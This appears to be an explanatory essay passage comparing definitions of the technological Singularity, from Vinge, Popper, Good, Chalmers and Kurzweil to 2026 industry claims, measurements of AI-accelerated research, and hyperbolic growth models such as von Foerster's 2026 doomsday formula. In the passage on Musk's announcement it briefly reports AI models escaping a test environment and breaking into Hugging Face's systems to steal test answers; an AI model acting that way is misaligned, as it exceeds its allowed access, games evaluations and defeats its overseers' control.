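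*Strong superhumanity* would need more than faster thinking. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like, so he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight. Presumably the dog would still think like a dog. Vinge added that something different might happen if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. In the 1998 list debate, he applied the same reasoning to uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers. If only their speed changed, they would be only weakly superhuman. He wrote that they would not become much greater within themselves, though outsiders would still see a form of superhumanity.

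Vinge's remarks on strong superhumanity are mostly about the self. Strongly superhuman minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit a problem. When people explain one another's behaviour, they assume separate minds that last for a lifetime and communicate slowly. If those assumptions failed, an observer might not know what to count as one agent, let alone what it wanted. This is a reason to expect that people would struggle to understand such minds as well as to keep up with them, but it applies only if such minds can exist. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind.

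Vinge had no direct evidence for the size of the gap. In 1993 he wrote of what would follow the Singularity, "I have only analogies to point to." The rise of humans among the animals is a single case, and evolution, not engineers, produced those minds. Hanson rejected the comparison outright, and Vinge came to find a milder view increasingly plausible.

If the premises are true, more time or information would not help a person comprehend the Singularity, just as it would not help a goldfish. Comprehension would be impossible in principle, at least with an unaltered human mind. The exception for altered minds is important. Vinge told Orban that after he used the word "singularity" on the 1982 panel, the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything except the name. Moravec said that the change would be smooth and intelligible to someone taking part, and that he meant to "ride that curve"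 himself.

Vinge accepted this in his 1998 message, agreeing that a person who became greater than human would be right to see the event as a horizon, which recedes as one approaches. But he doubted that it would be the same person. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which it seems odd to describe as merely enhancing the embryo. He had already told Kelly that someone who became a million or a billion times bigger would resemble their former self about as much as an adult resembles a zygote. On this view, someone at the top of Moravec's curve may well find it intelligible, but that person might not be Moravec in any sense he would recognise.

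### Tomorrow's discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper published an argument about predicting history that does not depend on minds greater than ours. It appears in the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. By "historicism" Popper meant the belief that social science can discover where history is going and forecast its course, as Marxists claimed to do. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* lists his steps, of which these carry the argument:

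1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Nearly all of the argument depends on the second premise. Popper thought it convincing in itself, writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire explains why he thought denying it was contradictory. If people could predict a future piece of knowledge, they would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. Someone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have made much of the discovery.

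This is unpredictability in principle, because Popper's argument is logical. The argument limits what people can predict about the *content* of a discovery. They may still be able to guess that a cure for some disease will arrive within twenty years, as long as they don't claim to know what the cure will be.

The limit also depends on who is predicting. A teacher can say exactly what the pupils will know next week because the teacher already knows it. Popper's argument applies to whoever is at the frontier of knowledge. Today that is humanity. After the Singularity it would be the superintelligences, who might be able to predict many of our discoveries but, like us, could not state their own in advance.

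Popper was writing about human societies, and his argument held just as well in 1857 as in 1957. It becomes an argument about the Singularity only if we add that machines will speed up discovery, so that more of what happens in any given period depends on things nobody knew at its start. Vinge expected this speedup, and thought that developments people had put "a million years" away, if they expected them at all, would probably come within the next century. The prediction horizon would then move closer, but only gradually, and Popper's argument gives no threshold at which the change becomes a Singularity. The argument also doesn't imply that people would be unable to understand the discoveries once they were made. Vinge was confident that Twain could have learned about the internet afterwards, though he could not have known about it in advance.

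### Why the definition appeals

Defining the Singularity by unpredictability covers all of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence. A definition tied to computers would fail if another route, such as biology, produced that intelligence first. Defining it by unpredictability also doesn't require an agreed measure of intelligence, a growth curve, a date or a theory of how a superhuman mind would work.

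Defining the Singularity by unpredictability also identifies what would be new about it. Fire, agriculture and the printing press all had consequences that nobody expected, but people who lived through those changes could learn how the new world worked. In the slides for a September talk, Vinge (2005) listed these inventions as possible comparisons with the Singularity and suggested that the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom was perhaps closer. The phrase "the world passes beyond our understanding" captures that difference, unlike "faster progress".

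In the 1998 debate, Vinge reduced his idea to the claims that technology will plausibly produce superhuman intelligence before long and that progress will then be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He stressed that this left the form of the posthuman world entirely unspecified, which he saw as a strength. Hanson, Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen all objected in their comments to calling that world unknowable, but "less understandable" is a milder phrase than "cannot predict or comprehend", and a historian could apply it to some extent to the arrival of electricity.

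## Definitions that need neither broken laws nor unpredictability

Someone could define the Singularity by the arrival of superhuman intelligence alone, and treat Vinge's other claim, that progress will then be harder to understand, as a forecast that might be false. In the 1998 debate, Bostrom separated claims about speed, superintelligence and unpredictability. Several writers have defined the Singularity only by how fast things change or only by the superintelligence that causes it.

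### Defining it by its cause

Good's intelligence explosion is the obvious candidate for a definition that needs neither broken laws nor unpredictability, although Good never called it a "singularity". *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) includes it, along with Michael Anissimov's definition, which is greater-than-human intelligence accelerating progress. Anissimov stressed that this excludes life extension, nanotechnology, flying cars and any progress that humans drive.

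The futurist John Smart, also on the list, expected technology to develop autonomously, to surpass humans in mental complexity, or to improve itself in what would look to us like an instant. He disagreed with the view that people could not comprehend what came afterwards, which is half of the second definition.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which distinguishes three uses of the word. The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, which is close to the second definition. The very strict sense is a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity, which is the mathematical reading that Xerxes defended against Hossenfelder. Chalmers adopted the core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

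Chalmers then set out Good's argument in steps. He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
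4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. An explosion on that timetable could take longer than most careers, and people could watch it happen.

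LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in the subject, summarises the support for each premise. The first depends on the thought that evolution has already produced human-level intelligence, or that engineers could copy a brain. The second depends on an *extensible* method, one that people can go on improving after it first works. Having children is a reliable way to make human-level intelligence, but doing it more skilfully does not produce minds far above human level, so it isn't obviously extensible. (This is also an answer to Bowden, who had recommended the usual method.)

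The argument depends most on its third premise, that a gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligence. If each step is harder than the last by more than the added intelligence can offset, the series could stall a little above human level, and there would be AI+ without AI++. Whether it stalls is an engineering question, and the argument does not rule out forecasting the answer.

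### Defining it by its pace

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "Singularity" through his books. His definition, which doesn't mention machines, describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life.

Kurzweil rejects the mathematical definition of the Singularity, and keeps a weak form of the unpredictability definition only to explain the name. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he wrote that growth will look almost vertical to people as they are now, but that the rates will stay finite and the curve will have no break. He also compared the Singularity to an event horizon, but argued that people can reason about life after it, just as physicists reason about the inside of a black hole without having been there. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he called the word a metaphor for our inability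 to comprehend such a radical change with our present intelligence. He expected people to keep up by enhancing their minds, much as Moravec meant to.

His own definition has a different problem, because an exponential curve has no special point. If some measure of technology doubles every ten years, the next ten years will add as much as all of history so far, and that would have been as true in 1850 as it is in 2026. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a similar point in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. From anywhere on such a curve, he says, it looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that we live at the turning point is poor evidence that we do.

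Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045 because he projects that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He chose that threshold, and a threshold of a million would give an earlier year on the same curve.

An old FAQ by the Extropians defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. Such a moment exists if progress does eventually slow. Yudkowsky complained that nothing follows from this definition, which gives no reason to think the moment matters.

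### Three schools that cannot all be right

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three schools: Event Horizon, Accelerating Change, and the Intelligence Explosion. He named Kurzweil as an advocate of Accelerating Change, and Good and himself as advocates of the Intelligence Explosion. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The core claims fit together well. Technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. At some point technology improves on human intelligence, which makes the world much stranger. Because intelligence produces technology, the improved minds can improve minds further.

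The strong claims contradict each other. In Accelerating Change, technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when AI and other inventions will arrive. In the Event Horizon school, nobody can predict anything once minds greater than ours exist. In the Intelligence Explosion, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, like a chain reaction in uranium, and progress starts to run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

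Yudkowsky gave the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. The Event Horizon school says this is impossible because we can't know what minds greater than ours will do. The Intelligence Explosion school rejects the forecaster's assumption that those minds will improve chips at the same pace as human engineers did.

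This matters for the second definition because a person can accept all three core claims and still think much of the future is foreseeable. Danaylov thought Vinge belonged to the Intelligence Explosion school as much as to the Event Horizon one, which seems right because Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the idea. Yudkowsky's own strong claim is also incompatible with the first definition, because in it the runaway ends when it reaches physical limits.

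### "We are in the Singularity"

In 2026 several heads of AI companies announced that the Singularity had begun or was close. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". In an interview hours later for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said he took the word to mean "the era that we're in", which makes his announcement almost true by definition.

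Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said nearly the same on a podcast, which Shivam's *AI singularity explained* dates to 25 July. Musk cited AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. In the best-known break-in, which had just become public, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Altman had been more careful a year earlier, when he wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code autonomously.

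Most of the researchers Business Insider asked disagreed with Altman. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, thought that Altman didn't believe it either, since Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Yampolskiy answered that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where one may not notice the crossing, but he saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because present systems don't keep learning as they work. Of those Shivam quotes from the article, only the author James Barrat agreed with Altman, and his reason was that AI had "slipped from our control", which concerns neither rapid progress nor self-improvement.

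Much of this disagreement is about what the word "Singularity" means. Yampolskiy rejected a definition based on pace, while Russell and Bostrom used Good's definition. The psychologist Gary Marcus also used Good's, and called the announcements "laughable" because the term usually means machines that can do anything an expert can do, and much more. Nobody in the exchange seems to have meant that a law of physics had failed.

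### Measuring the feedback loop

An advantage of Good's definition is that people can look for the process it describes. How strict the test is depends on what counts as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it for a system that designs and builds its successor with no human intervention. Recursive self-improvement is plainly happening in the first sense, but no company has shown it in the second.

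The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to unreleased models' scores. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many tests, the ratio was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

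A speed-up of some size at Anthropic looks likely, but there are reasons for caution. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the index might overstate the real improvement and that the earlier period might have been unusually slow. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

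But a doubled pace doesn't imply an explosion, as Yudkowsky's chain reaction shows. Suppose that people start one improvement a month, and that each improvement sets off k further ones of the same size. The total is then 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) as long as k is less than 1. If k stays at 0.5, the laboratory moves steadily at twice the pace its people would manage alone. If k stays at 0.9, it moves at ten times that pace. The sum grows without limit only if k reaches 1. This is a toy model, and METR did not estimate k, but it suggests looking for a speedup that keeps growing while people contribute less and less. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that finding.

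Anthropic's own staff guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. That need not conflict with METR's factor of two. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, one reader considered a team that spends half its time coding and can't speed up the other half. Even infinitely fast coding would at most double that team's output. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

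OpenAI measured how often its agents finish research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved.

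In OpenAI's report, as covered by the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. However, one researcher who works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said an agent had suggested important ones. The report also says that OpenAI's leading models had gained 16.4 points a year on a capability index since August 2025, compared with an estimated 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests a much smaller speed-up than Anthropic's.

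Google DeepMind found even less of a speed-up. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has a section headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's work, according to another iXBT article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). DeepMind's internal index rose about 30% faster after 1 April than before (0.118 points a month against 0.091), but the difference was not statistically significant, so the result doesn't rule out a modest speed-up.

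Six weeks later DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that DeepMind was progressing faster because of advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He was using the term in the loose sense, in which AI systems help build later ones, and Mint gives no measurement to compare with October's. The remark could reflect newer models, but either way it is weaker evidence than the report.

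The technology writer Ramez Naam sees the company data as a reason to doubt that a runaway is imminent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that tidy benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the length of task OpenAI's agents can reliably finish grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied. His argument counts against particular forecasts but leaves open whether the feedback exists. METR's figures suggest that it does, with people still in the loop.

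So whether the Singularity had begun by December 2026 depends on the definition:

| Definition | Has it begun? | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| First: known laws no longer apply | No | An effect that even a revised law could not cover |
| Second: outsiders cannot predict or comprehend it | Not in full, since people can still forecast and follow parts of what is happening | Forecasts no better than guesses, and explanations that no longer help experts |
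| Anissimov: greater-than-human intelligence accelerates progress | Not generally; AI accelerates some research, mostly as an assistant | Machines better than the best researchers at choosing and carrying out the work |
| Good and Chalmers: intelligence explosion | At most its early stages | A speed-up that keeps growing as the human contribution shrinks |
| Kurzweil: change fast and deep enough to transform human life | Not by Kurzweil's own date of 2045 | An agreed threshold, which nobody has supplied |

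### A Singularity that changes little

Definitions by cause avoid the problems of the other two, but an event could satisfy one of them and have little effect. Hero of Alexandria described a working steam turbine in the first century. If historians defined the Industrial Revolution as the first engine to turn heat into motion, they would have to date it to Roman Egypt, where the device changed almost nothing.

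These definitions could also be met without much changing in the world. Suppose an AI system designs its successor with no human help, but the successor is only 1% better and the series stalls after five rounds. That is still recursive self-improvement, even in the strict sense. Or suppose a machine surpasses every human thinker but costs so much to run that its owner can ask it only a few questions a year. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine to run. Programmers have long used one version of a compiler to build the next, and nobody calls that a Singularity.

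Yudkowsky complained that the Extropians' definition leaves unclear what follows from it, and the same complaint applies here. He could answer that, according to his strong claim, a chain reaction past the critical point would produce minds vastly more powerful than ours. But that is a prediction about what the cause will do. If it were part of the definition, we could no longer ask whether the Singularity will have large effects, because an event without them wouldn't count as a Singularity.

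A better definition requires that greater-than-human intelligence actually *take over* from people in driving progress. This rules out the stalled series, the unaffordable genius and compilers, and still leaves open what the new world will be like and whether anyone can foresee it. The drawback is a vague boundary, because machines could take over mathematics years before medicine, and people would have to decide how much of progress machines must drive before the definition is met.

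One way to locate the boundary is to ask how much progress would be lost without the machines, and how much without the people. In a rough version of this question, OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. An answer near 100% would mean the staff thought machines had taken over their laboratory's share of progress. Such opinions may be too high, though, and METR treated the twelvefold guesses at Anthropic as very weak evidence.

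## Whether progress could become infinite in a finite time

A laboratory's improvements could keep setting off further improvements forever without anything becoming infinite. If each round takes a year, the total is finite at every date. Progress could become infinite on a definite date only if the rounds got shorter quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. That would be a literal mathematical singularity. Several people have calculated when one might arrive, and the date in the best-known calculation, 13 November 2026, has now passed.

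### The growth equation

Let x be the level of technology, or of anything else that helps itself to grow, and suppose it changes at the rate

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a)

where t is time, k is a positive constant and a describes the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^a. Everything then depends on whether a is zero, negative or positive.

If a = 0, the growth rate is always k, and x grows exponentially as x = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. x becomes enormous but is finite at every date. If a is negative, the growth rate falls as x rises. With a = −1, for instance, x gains the same amount k every year, so its graph is a straight line.

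If a is positive, the growth rate rises as x rises, which is called hyperbolic growth. Moving all the x terms to one side and integrating gives

x^(−a) = x₀^(−a) − a·k·t

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at time t* = x₀^(−a)/(a·k). Since x^(−a) is 1 divided by a positive power of x, it can reach zero only if x becomes infinite. This is a finite-time blow-up, like the one in the Navier–Stokes equations.

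Take x₀ = 1, k = 0.02 and a = 1. The solution is x = 50/(50 − t), which goes to infinity at t* = 50 years. Growth starts at 2% a year. After 25 years x has doubled and is growing at 4% a year, after 40 years x is 5 and growing at 10%, and after 49 years x is 50 and growing at 100%. Exponential growth at a constant 2% would reach only about 2.7 by year 50.

Any positive a leads to a blow-up, though a smaller a takes longer. With a = 0.01, t* is 5,000 years. After the first century, that curve is only about 2% above the exponential, a difference too small to detect in any historical record of technology. So data can support the claim that growth has been speeding up, but they can hardly settle whether the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

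### Machines that speed up their own research

In 1996 Yudkowsky gave a short argument that progress could become infinite in a finite time, which Hanson (1996) quoted to dispute in *Re*, an email to the Extropians' list. In Yudkowsky's argument, computer power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so computer power "goes to infinity" four years after machines match human researchers.

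This is the growth equation with a = 1, except that the speed goes up in jumps. If the researchers benefited from each small gain immediately, the speed would become infinite after about 2.9 years.

Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as being smart, and asked for a more detailed argument that the doublings would continue. Two years later, in *Re*, an email to the same list, Yudkowsky (1998) agreed that the scenario was not plausible as it stood. He said that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He also called it a "pessimistic projection", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed. He no longer claimed that progress would become infinite, but he still expected it to be faster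 than the series of doublings in the years before the series reached infinity.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had already published a more careful model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered a society that spends a fixed sum each year on artificial computer scientists. Let c be the size of the whole computer-science community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending. Then

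dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheap, and in the second, computing gets cheaper faster when the community is large. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a purely human community would halve the cost of computing every four years, which was the actual rate at the time. Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. For large c, this is hyperbolic growth with a = 1, and c becomes infinite for any positive R.

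Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985 and would be a thousand times cheaper in forty years. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the human community, would therefore cost 100 million dollars in 2025. If society spent ten million dollars a year from then on, R would be 0.1 and the "infinity point" would arrive about 11 years later. Spending ten times as much would shorten the wait only to about four and a half years, and spending a tenth as much would lengthen it to a little over 21. The date depends much less on the budget than on the assumption that a community twice the size makes computing cheaper twice as fast.

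Hanson attacked that kind of assumption in the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea. He described an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. Its intelligence explodes to infinity only if the task stays equally hard, but engineers make the easiest improvements first. In the growth equation, if the difficulty of further progress rises as x^b, the exponent falls from 1 + a to 1 + a − b, and x does not become infinite in a finite time if b is at least as large as a.

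Hanson argued that this kind of offsetting is common. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century as people learned better ways to think and teach, but they rose at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips also became harder to design. Hanson also thought that smarter or faster workers would lower production costs once, raising the world's output in a single jump without necessarily raising its growth rate afterwards.

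Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, pointed to chess programs as a similar case. Their Elo ratings rose in nearly a straight line for over thirty years, although computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially. This fits Hanson's pattern, but the straight line is partly a result of the scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in odds. The same progress can look explosive or steady depending on how it is measured, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

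In the same debate, Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, said he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even very fast minds would have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and work with slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

Suppose that each doubling in Yudkowsky's series also requires one month of building and testing, which faster thinking cannot shorten. The first n doublings then take almost 4 years plus n months. That total grows without limit, so computer power is finite at every date and there is no singularity. But computer power would still have grown about 4,000-fold after five years, and it would be doubling every month. If the fixed delay were five years, the first doubling alone would take seven years. More's argument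 therefore removes the infinity for any fixed delay, but whether a surge follows depends on the delay's length.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The most famous forecast of a finite-time blow-up was about human population. Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published it in *Science* in November 1960 under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Von Foerster was an Austrian-American pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

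Von Foerster and his students started from births and deaths. If each person has a constant chance of having a child and of dying, population grows exponentially. Biologists usually add that crowding makes survival harder, so the growth rate falls as numbers rise and the population levels off. This model works well for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. The paper's main idea was that humans might be an exception, because they can communicate and form coalitions. All of humanity might act almost like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition would play better. The growth rate would then *rise* with the number of people. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) explains the same feedback through technology. Each generation makes some inventions, which support a slightly larger generation, which makes slightly more inventions.

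They left the strength of the effect open and fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, which went back about 2,000 years. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t the year. This solves the growth equation with a at about 1.01, so that twice as many people means a growth rate about twice as high. The typical error across two thousand years was only 7%.

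The fitted year was uncertain by 5.5 years either way, so naming a day was a joke. The year's decimal does point to mid-November, and von Foerster chose the 13th partly because it was his birthday, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), a report on a conference researchers held in Vienna to mark the day.

The paper presents its formula's absurd results with good humour. Extended backwards, the formula gives a population of one, an "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any astronomer's date for the start of the universe. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula also gives a population of 179 billion one year before doomsday. Using the paper's figure for the world's land area, the density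 reaches one person per square metre only about eleven hours before doomsday.

The paper argued that hunger would probably not stop this, because technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations. Our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, it said: "They will be squeezed to death." It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population constant, which in 1960 would have meant halving the birth rate.

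Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as the historian Alan MacEachern recounts in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The researchers defended their calculations, and for thirty years the formula did better than most professional forecasts. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby revisited it in *Science* in 1987, under the title *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with the World Bank figures in FRED's *Population, Total for World*.

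| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.30 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.16 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.22 |

The actual population was above the curve until the mid-1990s, when the curve overtook it. After that, the forecast quickly became much too high. On the Friday when the population was predicted to become infinite, there were about 8.3 billion people.

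Growth rates would have given an earlier warning than population totals. Under the formula, annual population growth should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at over 2% in 1963 and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. So the feedback had stopped working within three years of the paper's publication, but this didn't show in the totals for another three decades because the real population started out larger than the formula's figure. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026) that von Foerster's analysis was right just when it ceased to be valid.

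The demographer Dean Spears explains in the same article that the authors had misread the cause of the boom, which came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children. Death rates can't keep falling at the same pace forever. People also began to have fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is roughly the cut that von Foerster wanted, but it happened without a peoplo-stat. Technology kept improving but no longer led to more people, which broke the loop.

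The date was also less certain than the margin of 5.5 years suggested, because a statistical margin allows for errors in the data but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page with an interactive version of the model, points out that moving doomsday to about 2100 and adjusting the exponent also gives a reasonable fit.

### Benford's resistive term

In the 1998 debate, Gregory Benford objected that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that the real world always has such a term. Machines have faults, power supplies fail, and people who feel left behind may fight back.

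One such term is a factor (1 − x/K), where K is a ceiling:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a)·(1 − x/K)

While x is small compared with K, the factor is close to 1 and growth is hyperbolic as before. As x approaches K, the factor approaches zero and growth stops. A quantity that starts below K can never pass it, so it can't become infinite, however large a is.

Adding a limit on resources can make a formula fit the population record without explaining what happened. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds such a limit to von Foerster's model and finds that the corrected curve can follow the real population reasonably well. But people didn't stop having large families because they had reached a limit on resources. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly, which a quantity rising towards a fixed ceiling would not do.

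Benford's claim is also too broad, because some resistance only postpones the blow-up. In the earlier example, x becomes infinite after 50 years. If a steady loss of 1% of x each year is subtracted, the growth still exceeds the loss, and x becomes infinite after about 69 years. To prevent the infinity, the resistance has to strengthen as x grows, at least as fast as the feedback does. Physical ceilings and Hanson's rising difficulty would do that, but ordinary breakdowns and friction might not.

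### Newer curves

If computers can do research, more output could again lead to more researchers, as it did until the 1960s. A company can use its profits to build more computers whether or not people want more children. Economists and forecasters have therefore returned to studying hyperbolic growth, more carefully than von Foerster did.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of this type to world economic output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks, so the model produces a range of futures instead of one curve, and its errors can be measured. In the model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman did not believe this would happen, and growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable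 over long periods. When he changed the model so that production used up natural resources, the economy could collapse instead of exploding.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out which assumptions lead to two kinds of economic singularity. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. This can happen if machines take over all production of goods while technology improves at a steady pace. If growth starts at 2% a year and the rate itself rises by 2% a year, it reaches 4% after about 35 years and 8% after about 70, but it never becomes infinite. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. This can happen if machines also take over research, and existing ideas make new ones easier to find. The simplest case is the growth equation with a positive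 a.

The same three economists explain why neither might occur. If even one essential task resists automation and nothing can substitute for it, that task takes up more and more of the economy's effort while everything else becomes cheap, and overall growth depends on the slow task. This adds a mechanism to More's objection.

A more recent curve describes the growth of AI systems' "time horizon", METR's measure of how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, used the curve in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one version of the forecast, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, all the infinitely many doublings together take D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D months. If the first doubling took five months, the time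 horizon would become infinite after 50 months.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticized these forecasts, partly because the starting point hardly affects the date. The length of task that AI can do today does not appear in the sum 10D, so a system limited to one-second tasks would reach infinity at the same time as one that could do hour-long tasks. Titotal also found little justification for the shape of the curve, and thought it matched METR's earlier measurements poorly.

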